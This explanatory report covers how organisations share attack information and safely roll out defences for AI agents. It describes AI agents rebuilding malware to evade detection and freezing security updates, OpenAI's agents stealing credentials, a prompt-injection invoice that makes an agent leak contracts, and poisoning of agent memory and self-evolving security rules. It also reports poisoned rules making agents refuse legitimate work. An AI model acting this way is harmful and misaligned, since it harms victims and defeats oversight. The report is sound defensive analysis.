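Indicators are quick to share because software can block an address without anyone understanding the attack. They also expire fastest. Suppose the proportion of shared addresses that are still useful halves every six hours. If members receive a list after one hour, 89% of it still works, but after a day only 6% does. A description of behaviour that loses half its value in six months loses very little in a day. Organisations therefore need to share indicators automatically, but they can take time to write a good description.

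Attackers are using AI to make indicators obsolete even sooner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if one did, rebuilt the malware until it got through. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can deploy them. Some of the malware was designed to freeze security updates on the victim's computer, which would have stopped newly shared signatures from reaching it.

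A simple indicator can still be very valuable. A list of stolen credentials helped OpenAI and Hugging Face to connect their two investigations.

### Three days from timeline to detection rules

Descriptions of an attacker's behaviour can spread quickly when a victim publishes a detailed account. Three days after Hugging Face released its technical timeline, Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, matched each stage of the intrusion to detection rules that its customers could already switch on. The agents had made Hugging Face's dataset software run their code, and Elastic had rules that raise an alert when a web service unexpectedly starts a command shell or a download tool. Elastic listed 22 rules for the stage when the agents used stolen cluster and cloud credentials.

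Elastic worked only from public information. It advises customers to concentrate on four signs:

- a data-processing service starts a shell or downloader
- a program collects credentials
- those credentials turn up in unusual activity
- a new program contacts an unfamiliar destination

The agents had moved their control channel between ordinary public services, so a list of addresses would soon have gone out of date. An attacker who changes tools and addresses will probably still produce at least one of these signs.

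Hugging Face had also noticed habits that suggested an AI agent was at work, such as repeating an action that had already worked, or following a skilled exploit with a malformed command. Elastic recommends using these habits to help interpret other alerts, but warns against blocking activity based on them alone.

The mapping is good evidence that others can reuse a detailed account within days, but it doesn't show that the rules would have stopped the attack. Elastic replayed the intrusion with mock data, does not claim complete coverage and has a commercial interest in showing that its product was ready. Its rules also suit conventional break-ins better than the malicious invoice. That attack caused an agent to send email from its own account and would probably have triggered few of the rules.

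### One invoice, from report to publication

Suppose the invoice attack worked partly because the agent product the company bought lets the agent save instructions from incoming mail to its memory and send attachments to any address without approval. Every other customer is then exposed to the same attack, and the developer could fix it for all of them.

The company first records the malicious text, the employee's request, the versions of the model and product, the agent's tools and what the agent did. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) recommends sharing details of the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker and how the victim detected the incident. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, based its incident records on STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format that security software can read. STIX has separate, linked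 entries for details such as an attacker's address, a method of attack and a recommended response. An address entry can include an expiry date. A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), specifies how to deliver these records. A sharing centre puts STIX records on a server, and its members' software regularly checks for new ones.

Next, the company removes private data. The invoice may name a real supplier and its bank account, and the agent's log contains the stolen contracts. The company can substitute invented details, but it should keep the wording and position of the hidden instruction because the attack may depend on them. It should then test the edited invoice on an isolated copy of the agent. If the edits have broken the attack, the developer will receive a harmless document and may conclude there is nothing to fix.

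The developer verifies the report by running the test on its own copy of the product. It also runs the same task without the hidden instruction, to check that the agent doesn't forward contracts anyway.

The developer now knows about a working attack that it has no fix for. Other customers need a warning, but a full account would help attackers. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. Red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information can go to colleagues and clients who need it, or only to colleagues if the label adds "strict". Recipients can share green information within the security community but not publicly, and can share clear information with anyone. The developer could label the invoice red and send customers an amber warning advising them to require approval for mail to new addresses, which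 they can do without seeing the attack. The labels only work if recipients respect them, because labelling information doesn't encrypt it.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw and the developer agree when to publish it, and they keep it private while the developer prepares a fix. To prevent indefinite delays, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if no patch exists. That should be long enough to add an approval step, but it may be too short to retrain a model. For a weakness in a model, it would be more realistic to set a deadline for adding a temporary safeguard to the product and allow retraining to follow later.

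When the update is ready, the developer sends it to customers along with the test. Each customer runs the test on a copy of its own agent with dummy contracts, before and after updating. The first run indicates whether the attack worked in that customer's setup, and the second whether the update blocks it. Customers should also check that the agent can still send contracts to their lawyers when an employee asks.

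Customers then tell the developer which version they are running and how many test attacks succeeded. This reveals far less than their logs would, and helps the developer decide when it is safe to publish more. Attackers would also read a public report, just as the Toronto worm read advisories. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit flaws before their targets install the patches. One of them also appeared to search bug-bounty submissions, the reports that researchers send to companies hoping for a reward.

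The public account could describe the behaviour, the affected versions and the fix without including the invoice used in the attack. Leaving out the invoice delays attackers only a little, since many could write a similar one from the description. It also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the fix works, so the developer should give the invoice to researchers it has vetted.

### Alerts that receivers can check for themselves

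Sharing lessons from an attack takes time, partly because people have to decide whether to believe each report. Worms like Slammer spread too fast for people to respond, so computers had to warn each other automatically. But if they accepted every warning, an attacker could send false ones that made them block legitimate traffic. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a way for computers to warn each other about worms without trusting the sender.

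One answer is the self-certifying alert, a message that lets the receiver reproduce the attack. It identifies the vulnerable program, the type of attack and the exact messages that trigger it. The alert for the Slammer worm was 457 bytes long, including the worm's 376-byte message. It also marked where in that message the worm supplied the address of the code to run next.

The receiver of an alert keeps a copy of the program in a virtual machine. It takes the worm's message from the alert, replaces the worm's address with the address of a harmless function called Verified, and sends the altered message to the copy. If Verified runs, the program is vulnerable, no matter who sent the alert. The check takes about as long as an infection would.

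The receiver then analyses how the attack takes control and builds its own filter, which blocks any worm that uses the same path through the program. A successful check rules out a false alarm, but a check can fail on a real attack, for example if the attack depends on the order in which parts of the program happen to run. In experiments with Slammer, Code Red and Blaster, Costa and colleagues found that the system could contain fast worms without blocking harmless traffic.

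An alert about a prompt injection could work in a similar way. It would contain the malicious invoice with the attacker's address marked, the employee's request and a list of the tools the agent needs. The receiving company would replace the address with a test mailbox and put a random code in a dummy contract. If the code arrived in the mailbox, the company would know that the agent had leaked the contract, without asking a model to judge the result. The company would also need to run the test without the injection, as the developer did.

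An injection may work only some of the time, so the company would have to run the test repeatedly, as with the replay before a restart. If an injection works one time in five, 14 attempts give a 95% chance of catching it. The result would also apply only to the setup tested. Costa and colleagues require the test copy to have the same configuration as the real program, which for an agent includes the model version, standing instructions, tools and memory. A provider may update a hosted model at any time, so the company would have to keep retesting.

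The automatic filter is the hardest part to reproduce. Vigilante can trace how an attack takes control of an ordinary program. Researchers cannot yet trace how a sentence influences a language model well enough to build a filter with the same guarantee against false alarms. The company could still use a confirmed alert to tighten permissions or write a rule with a system such as AgentAntibody, but it would have to test the result on ordinary mail.

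Vigilante's alerts are also working attacks, so it checks each one in a virtual machine and destroys the machine afterwards. A company would likewise have to keep an alert containing a prompt injection away from its working agents. Broadcasting makes sense for a worm that is already spreading widely, but broadcasting an attack seen only once would give its text to many new attackers, so restricted distribution would be safer.

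MITRE's *Secure AI v2* (2025) includes a plan to produce verifiable and reproducible reports of AI vulnerabilities. Such reports would provide much of what a self-certifying alert needs, though people might still have to run the tests.

### Who shares such knowledge now

The Morris worm infected an estimated 6,000 computers in November 1988, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Experts soon found ways to stop it, but many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and couldn't receive the instructions by email. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding CERT/CC, which still coordinates the disclosure of flaws. Its help is especially useful when a flaw affects several developers or when one of them doesn't reply.

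Companies in the same industry often share what they learn from attacks through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Banks, hospitals and technology companies have their own centres, and MS-ISAC serves US state and local governments. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that these governments are handling more of their own defence after changes in federal support for MS-ISAC. The pilot will test whether OpenAI's technology can help them find weaknesses and decide which to fix first.

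The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. It was still being planned in February 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that, according to an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a draft memo was going through government departments and there was no timeline. A separate organisation, which announced its launch in October 2025, already uses the name.

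IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. This seems sensible for companies that only use agents, because a hospital, for example, is more likely to act on a warning from a centre it already knows. A new centre could be more useful to AI companies, whose customers are in every sector.

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which explains how the agency protects and uses the reports it receives (CISA, 2025). The agency's position has weakened since then. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of the task force announced in October have left CISA out. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force has set up subcommittees on incident reporting and on working with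 infrastructure operators. It also notes that the 2015 law protecting much of this information sharing is due to lapse on 11 December.

A newer US body, Gold Eagle, collects reports of software vulnerabilities, ranks them and coordinates fixes. The White House (2026) launched it in July and said it was already receiving reports from several industries. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. It might handle a flaw like the one in Artifactory well, but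 it is less clear how it would handle an attack like the malicious invoice, which can work without any software bug.

Organisations can report attacks through MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, which began in October 2024. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and a community of trusted contributors receives anonymised data about real ones. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) explains that organisations join this community by submitting an incident, which gives them a reason to take part. However, a company with no incident to report may need the warnings just as much. MITRE's plans for 2025 included faster sharing and more real cases in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

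AI developers also have the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could help when several companies' models have the same weakness, because each company can retrain its own model. But only developers of the most advanced models can join, so the purchasing company would have to go through its model provider.

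### Does sharing reduce repeat attacks?

There is little direct evidence that sharing information about attacks prevents later ones, even though sharing centres have existed for decades. Comparing a centre's members with other companies would not settle the question, because members may also spend more on security. And when a company blocks an address reported through a centre, it often cannot tell whether an attack would otherwise have succeeded.

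Organisations worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Each day, infected computers generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. Researchers worked out how the worm produced the list. Early in 2009, Microsoft, security companies and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked the addresses before the attackers could use them. The attackers then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, so the group recruited more address registries around the world to keep up.

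The group largely kept the attackers from using those addresses to control the infected computers, although later versions of Conficker could also pass updates directly between computers. It had much less success with cleaning. Victims each had to clean and patch their own computers, and millions were still infected two years later. The case suggests that sharing works best when a few organisations can act for everyone, as the registries did.

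Publishing what is known about an attack doesn't seem to be enough. On ClawHub, users could still download one malicious skill about two months after a security firm exposed it.

Laboratory results are more encouraging. GuardrailAgent's collections of public jailbreaks and the volunteers' rules for AgentAntibody suggest that defensive knowledge can help people who did not discover it, though neither study involved one company learning from another's incident.

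A sharing centre could measure the effect more directly. If it cannot send a new test and rule to every member at once, it could choose the order at random. It could then send harmless copies of the attack to members who agreed to take part, and compare the attack's success rate among those who already have the rule with the rate among those still waiting for it.

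## What can go wrong when a defence update is sent to everyone?

Sending a rule to every agent within an hour can stop a worm, but a bad rule sent that quickly can disable them all. An update can crash the systems it should protect or block legitimate work. An attacker can also manipulate a defence that learns automatically so that it generates a harmful rule. Even an update that works as intended may leave every agent with the same vulnerability.

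### A routine update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch programs start and files change. The company regularly sends customers small files of detection rules so it can respond to new attacks without releasing new software. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (2024). TechTarget reports that the crashes halted airline services and disrupted hospitals and government agencies. CrowdStrike was not responding to an emergency when it sent the file, which its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes as part of regular operations, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

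According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the crash happened because the definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program that applied the rules received only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read it. When one of the new rules required a particular value there, the program tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

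A validator had checked the new rules, but it also expected 21 inputs. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st field. Several earlier files of the same type had worked on customers' machines, but they didn't use that field, so their success was no evidence that it would work. Loading the new file on one ordinary Windows computer would probably have exposed the mistake within minutes.

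The software loads early in start-up, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows installations were back online by 29 July. CrowdStrike has since corrected the count and made the program check the length of its list before reading from it. The company now tests every new rule in the program itself, releases rules in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

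Urgent defensive work can cause similar accidents. In December 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, was protecting customers against a serious flaw in the React web software. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers enlarged a memory buffer so that its filters could inspect longer requests, and released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger buffer, so they switched the tool off. This second change could have waited, but they made it through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Switching the tool off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years, and websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

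### Teaching a defence the wrong lesson

When a defence learns from attacks, the attacker supplies some of its training material. Researchers met this problem in the 2000s when they built programs to write worm signatures, which are patterns that identify a worm's network traffic. One program, Polygraph, looked for strings that suspicious samples had in common. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the samples were irrelevant traffic collected by mistake. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that an attacker who designed the irrelevant traffic could defeat Polygraph when that traffic made up 50% of the samples.

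In this attack, the worm sends a decoy with each copy of itself. The decoy shares long random strings with that copy but lacks the short fixed strings the worm needs to break in. Polygraph first groups the samples whose common strings are least likely to occur in normal traffic. Long random strings are rarer than short fixed ones, so Polygraph pairs each copy with its decoy and builds a signature from the random strings. The next copy contains different random strings, so the signature doesn't match it.

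In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song also studied how malicious training samples can thwart signature learning. *Limits of Learning-based Signature*, by Venkataraman, Blum and Song, sets limits on how quickly any signature-learning program can find the right signature while an adversary interferes. Replaying each sample, as Vigilante does, should expose simple decoys because they cannot take control of a program. But Perdisci and colleagues warn that deeper analysis of the samples cannot always prevent such attacks.

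Replay would not stop a newer attack, because the incident in that attack really happens. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, targeted Self-Evolving Defense, which writes rules from the harm its judge finds. They hid an instruction in outside content, telling a Slack agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly identified the harm. But the resulting rule could treat adding anyone to a channel as dangerous, whoever asked for it.

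With a clean memory, agents running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one poisoned incident, they completed 18. The size of the effect varied, with 52% completed in a second batch of runs, but all ten runs in each batch showed some loss. Unrelated tasks still worked, and the defence blocked the original injection in all 60 later attempts. An operator who looked only at the attack success rate would therefore miss the failed legitimate requests.

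The attack needs an agent that follows the injection. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 ignored it in all eight attempts, so the system had no incident to learn from. Five more direct attacks on the defence also failed, including false records meant to deceive the judge and an attempt to hide the attacker's instructions inside a rule. Noor and Jiang did not test shared libraries, but sharing could remove some of resistant models' protection. One easily deceived agent could generate a bad rule, which the library would then pass to agents that would have ignored the injection.

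An attacker can also plant false information in an agent's ordinary memory. Using only normal queries, an attack published in 2025 got malicious records into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports these figures but notes that the test conditions were largely idealised.

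In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories through documents that a user asked an assistant to read. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to influence an agent's actions. When a later session retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

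Whether an attack carries over into later sessions depends on the memory system as well as the model. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed one malicious instruction in a tool's output and followed agents using five memory systems through later sessions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack affected at least one later session in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the attackers tuned the wording to each system, the range rose to 30–71%. In a harder test, with tasks from several fields and about 50 earlier conversations already in memory, the range was 0–45%.

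These experiments poisoned individual agents' memories, not a shared library of security rules, so they don't measure the risk to a sharing centre. They do suggest protecting a shared library the way RTW-A protects memory, so that an agent can propose a rule but not approve it.

### Five thousand false alarms a day

A rule with a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% can block far more legitimate actions than attacks. If a provider's agents take a million legitimate actions a day, the rule blocks 5,000 of them. If there are also 100 attacks a day and the rule stops 95, only 1.9% of its 5,095 blocks are correct. Checking the false alarms at two minutes each would take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

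False blocks are more likely to interrupt long tasks. If each action has a 0.5% chance of being falsely blocked, a task with 20 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one false block. An average rate also doesn't show who is affected. The 5,000 blocks might be spread across all users, or they might all fall on a few law firms whose agents routinely send contracts to outsiders.

Small tests easily miss a low false-alarm rate. A rule that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions has a 61% chance of passing a trial of 100 such actions without a false alarm. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one false alarm, the trial needs about 600 harmless actions, or about 30,000 if the rate is 0.01%.

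A rule can be too broad even when no attacker is involved. Le and colleagues found this when their judge misread harmless tasks. Noor and Jiang saw the same mistake when an agent added a colleague or summarised a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it, but they did not measure how often it happens.

They tried two remedies. The first gives the rule writer a similar but harmless example alongside the attack. The second checks each new rule before the system saves it. A model writes eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the system tests whether the rule would reject them and whether it accounts for who made the request. If the rule is too broad, the system rewrites it up to twice and confirms that it still detects the original attack.

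| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | 52% | 44% |
| With a harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| With the gate | 88% | 60% |
| Without poisoning | 100% | 100% |

The defence still blocked the injection in every test. Some of the remaining refusals happened because the agent applied the rule too cautiously, even though the rule correctly allowed the action. Checking a rule's wording is therefore not enough, and the rule also has to be tested with an agent using it.

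Other systems try to avoid overbroad rules with fewer resources. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) instructs the model that writes the rules to check whether a rule would match a harmless task and to narrow it if so. This check is useful, but it relies on the model's judgement of its own work. Hu and Hooi activate only the rules most relevant to a prompt's apparent method of attack, so a bad rule has fewer chances to interfere.

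### One gap in every agent

Even a correct update can make many agents fail together if they all have the same weakness. Differences between systems limited the damage in both outages above. Linux and macOS computers did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Cloudflare's newer traffic software, written in another programming language, did not have the bug that brought down the older version.

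Running agents on a mix of models could also protect them, but it raises the chance of losing at least some. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working against any given model. A company that runs all its agents on one model has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If it divides them equally among ten models with unrelated weaknesses, it will almost certainly never lose them all at once, but it has a 65% chance of losing some. The average number lost is the same in both cases. Mixing models therefore helps a company that has to keep working during an attack, but it backfires if every agent can read the same contracts, because the attacker needs to compromise only one agent to read them.

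Models can share weaknesses. Yang and colleagues tuned their attacks against GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same wording had strong effects on three other models. Each additional model also requires more testing. Noor and Jiang's gate did better than the harmless example on Nemotron and worse on gpt-oss-120b, so a team using both models could not assume that the best fix for one was best for the other.

Varying the checks is much cheaper than maintaining ten kinds of agent. Text that fooled the agent is less likely to fool a judge from another developer, or an ordinary program that checks recipients against a list, than a judge that runs on the agent's own model.

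### A safer route for updates

CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends testing updates, releasing them gradually and preparing a way to stop and reverse them. It also makes sense to give security rules a signature, an expiry date and a record of approval. Suppose a provider wants to send 10,000 purchasing agents the rule that holds confidential documents addressed to unlisted recipients.

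1. **Sign the rule.** The provider signs it with a secret key, and each agent's runtime rejects any rule whose signature doesn't match. This shows who sent the rule and that nobody has altered it. It does not show that the rule is safe, since CrowdStrike's faulty file was genuine. The key must also stay out of the agents' reach, unlike the one that OpenAI's agents stole from Artifactory.

2. **Test it on attacks and normal work.** The permanent test built from the malicious invoice is a good start, and covers more than AgentAntibody's replay of a single event. The provider should add new variants and run everything in the same software that customers use.

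3. **Release it in stages.** The provider starts with its own agents, then moves to 1% of customers' agents, then 10%, then all of them. If the 10,000 agents take a million actions a day, the 1% stage covers 10,000 of those actions, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 50 false blocks in a day. The early group needs to include unusual customers, such as a law firm. Cloudflare now releases some changes to its free customers first and moves more slowly with its most critical services, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*.

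4. **Reverse it automatically.** The provider decides in advance what counts as failure, such as a sharp rise in blocked messages or a fall in completed tasks. The runtime then restores the last working rules without waiting for a person. This mechanism must keep working when the updated part crashes. Restoring the rules doesn't send the messages they held back, so someone still has to review those.

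5. **Set an expiry date.** A temporary rule stops after 30 days, for example, unless someone reruns the tests and renews it. Otherwise bad rules can linger. In Noor and Jiang's experiment, agents recovered to only 60% to 65% of legitimate tasks during later harmless use, and the bad rule was still in memory. The provider should get a warning before an important rule expires, because an attacker can try again afterwards.

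6. **Record who approved it.** The record should name the person and include the incident, the test results and the agents that received the rule. If the rule turns out to be poisoned, the team can then find others from the same source.

Efforts to make updates safer can also cause failures. Cloudflare (2026) describes an outage in February 2026 that began with a change intended to replace a risky manual step with an automated one, as part of the company's own programme for safer updates.

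### When to block before testing

An outbreak keeps growing while a team tests the fix. In the earlier example with ten-hour cleaning, the number of infected agents doubles every 83 minutes, so a four-hour delay multiplies it by 7.4. With two-hour cleaning, the same delay multiplies it by 1.5. If a worm's infections double every three days, a day of testing lets them grow by 26%.

A staged release can also help attackers. CISA warns that attackers study patches to find the flaws the patches fix, so an attacker can use a copy sent to the first customers to target those who haven't received it yet. A security rule written in plain language would be even easier to study than a software patch.

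Whether to act early depends on how much legitimate work the block would stop. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 agents are infected, and each infection costs $10,000. Waiting four hours in the fast outbreak allows about 130 more infections, which cost $1.3 million. Stopping all the agents' outgoing mail for those four hours might cost $50 per agent per hour, or $2 million. Holding only messages to new recipients might disrupt a tenth as much work and cost $200,000. Stopping all mail would therefore cost more than waiting, but the narrower block would be the best choice if it stops the worm.

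If an attack is spreading or doing irreversible harm too quickly to wait for full testing, the team should send out an emergency block first. The block should be narrow, easy to reverse and set to expire within hours. Removing a permission is usually safer than adding a complicated rule, because it leaves less new behaviour to test. The team should still try the block on one real agent before sending it out, to check that the agent starts and can complete a simple task. It can then run the remaining tests while the block is in force.

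### A cure that spreads like a worm

In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that appeared to be a cure for another worm, Blaster. Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Fisher (2003) reported in *Security Experts Decry Good Worm* that Welchia was due to delete itself in 2004.

Welchia searched for new targets so aggressively that it flooded local networks. Company networks also failed when too many computers downloaded the patch at once, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. According to Weaver's *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), three quarters of the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet was reportedly unusable. Blaster had disrupted networks much less. Welchia also opened a back door on the computers it entered. In *White Worms Don't Work* (2006), Weaver and Ellis think it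 installed the patch mainly to keep competitors out.

Better engineering could have reduced the traffic, but the objection about consent would have remained. Schneier argues in *Benevolent Worms* that a good way of distributing software lets people choose what to install, stop the installation and remove the software later. A worm spreads best when people can't do any of these things, so giving them these choices makes it less effective.

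A worm that spreads a fix is also hard to control. Its writer cannot test it on every computer it might enter, and a mistake in choosing targets spreads along with the fix. Weaver and Ellis point out that infecting someone else's computer is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and that a worm can easily cross borders.

A self-spreading cure may also arrive too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated a worm among 300,000 vulnerable computers and released an equally fast cure when only 30 were infected. In the median run, the cure saved less than 3% of the computers. Even a cure released at the same moment as the worm would save only half on average. An ordinary update system has the owners' permission, and it can be faster because it already has a list of computers to contact.

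Cowpox, the image that spreads between agents and displaces an infectious one, doesn't raise the problem of consent if one company runs all the agents, but that company could usually update them directly. A fix that spreads by itself is more tempting for neglected devices that have no update system. Even for those, internet providers could block the worm's traffic, or researchers could take over an address it depends on, as happened with WannaCry, without running their own code on other people's machines.

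### Patches the vendor never approved

Companies may soon be able to use AI agents to find flaws in other people's software and patch their own copies without waiting for the vendor. Schneier, Adkins and Evron speculate about this in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). They expect it to improve security, but ask whether the patches would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable for a bad one.

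A company that asks a model to patch its software has agreed to the change, unlike the owners of the computers that Welchia patched. But the software's vendor doesn't know about the patch, so the vendor's next update may overwrite it and reopen the flaw, or fail because it assumes the original code is still there. If thousands of companies ask the same model to fix the same flaw, they may all install the same mistake, and no vendor could recall it.

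These risks are easier to accept when the alternative is leaving a known flaw open for weeks. A company could test its patch on a copy of the system, install it as a temporary fix and send it to the vendor with the test that exposed the flaw. When the official patch arrives, the company can run the same test on that patch before removing the temporary one.

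## Why do organisations report, share and patch, or fail to?

A fix protects only the organisations that install it. The Slammer and WannaCry worms both spread after fixes were available. Developers can also seldom write a fix until a victim describes the attack. Reporting an attack and installing a fix both burden the organisation that does them, while much of the benefit goes to others.

### When protection pays only if others protect too

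In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves when their risk depends on what other firms do. In their first example, an airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen them. Agents that trust each other's messages create a similar problem.

Suppose a manufacturer and its supplier each run an agent. Without protection, an agent has a 40% chance of being compromised by an outside attack in a given year, and a compromised agent has a 50% chance of passing the attack to its partner. Protection costs $360,000 a year and stops every outside attack, but it doesn't screen messages from the partner's agent. A firm whose agent is compromised by either route loses $1 million, and a second compromise in the same year adds no further loss. The table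 shows each firm's expected cost for the year.

| | Supplier protects | Supplier does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer protects** | $360,000 each | Manufacturer $560,000, supplier $400,000 |
| **Manufacturer does not protect** | Manufacturer $400,000, supplier $560,000 | $520,000 each |

If the supplier has protection, the manufacturer saves $40,000 by buying it too. If the supplier has none, buying protection leaves the manufacturer $40,000 worse off, because an attack may still come in through the supplier. So when both firms are protected, or neither is, neither firm can save money by changing its decision alone. Each firm's costs are $160,000 higher when neither is protected, but both would have to buy protection to avoid them.

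More generally, let p be the chance of a direct compromise, q the chance that an attack arrives through an unprotected partner, L the loss and c the cost of protection. A firm gains from protection if c < pL when its partner is protected, but only if c < p(1 − q)L when its partner is unprotected, because in a share q of cases the loss would happen anyway. Here q is 0.2, so the limits are $400,000 and $320,000, and the cost of protection falls between them. Each additional unprotected partner reduces the value of protection further. With nine, it would be worth only about $54,000 a year to the manufacturer.

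Kunreuther and Heal conclude that getting such firms to protect themselves takes regulation, taxes or a coordinating body such as an industry association. Fining only one firm can be enough. If the manufacturer alone faced a $50,000 fine for going unprotected, it would buy protection whatever the supplier did, and the supplier would then gain by buying it too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when a few firms buying protection can lead the rest to do the same. Changing the protection so that it also screened the partner's messages would work too, because each firm would then save money by buying it even if the other did not.

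### Reasons to stay quiet, and reasons to wait

Reporting is harder to encourage, because a company can benefit from other victims' warnings without sending any of its own, which economists call free-riding. Suppose the purchasing company spends $20,000 preparing a clean copy of the malicious invoice, and its report saves 50 other customers $5,000 each. Overall, the companies gain $230,000, but the one that reported loses $20,000. One way to discourage free-riding is MITRE's rule that organisations join its sharing community by submitting an incident.

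Customers can also free-ride on updates. A cautious company prefers to let others install an update first and find out whether it breaks anything. If every customer waits, none of them gets the fix or learns whether it causes problems. A staged rollout avoids this because the provider chooses who installs the update first.

A report can also hurt the company that makes it. Customers may leave, and their lawyers may use a frank account of its mistakes against it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers often tell breach investigators not to write a full report, so that nobody can demand it in court. This protects the company in a lawsuit, but its engineers may not learn what they need to know to keep the attacker from getting back in.

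Investors seem to punish companies that hide attacks. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. In the month of discovery, share prices fell by about 0.7% for disclosed attacks and 3.6% for withheld ones. Companies tended to withhold the more serious attacks, so the difference is weak evidence that disclosure reduces the loss, but better evidence that voluntary reports understate how serious attacks are.

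Even an organisation with nothing to hide may delay a fix to keep a useful agent running. Suppose a hospital can update its booking agent now, which would cause $20,000 of disruption, or wait five days until Sunday, when the update would cause $2,000. Each day of waiting carries a 0.1% chance of a compromise that costs the hospital $2 million. Waiting saves $18,000 and adds $10,000 to the hospital's own expected losses, so it waits. But if a compromise would also cost patients and suppliers $3 million, the total expected loss from waiting is $25,000, which exceeds the saving, and the hospital should update at once. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice on 27 June when they let the ExploitGym run continue, and Hugging Face later suffered part of the harm.

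Many OpenClaw users were still running old versions 11 days after an urgent patch, but delays like this are normal. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, while mass exploitation typically began within five days. Those figures predate models that can write exploits quickly, so such delays may now be more dangerous.

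### Which reporting duties apply in December 2026

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, comes closest to a legal duty to warn other victims. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that they report once, through a shared platform, to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold.

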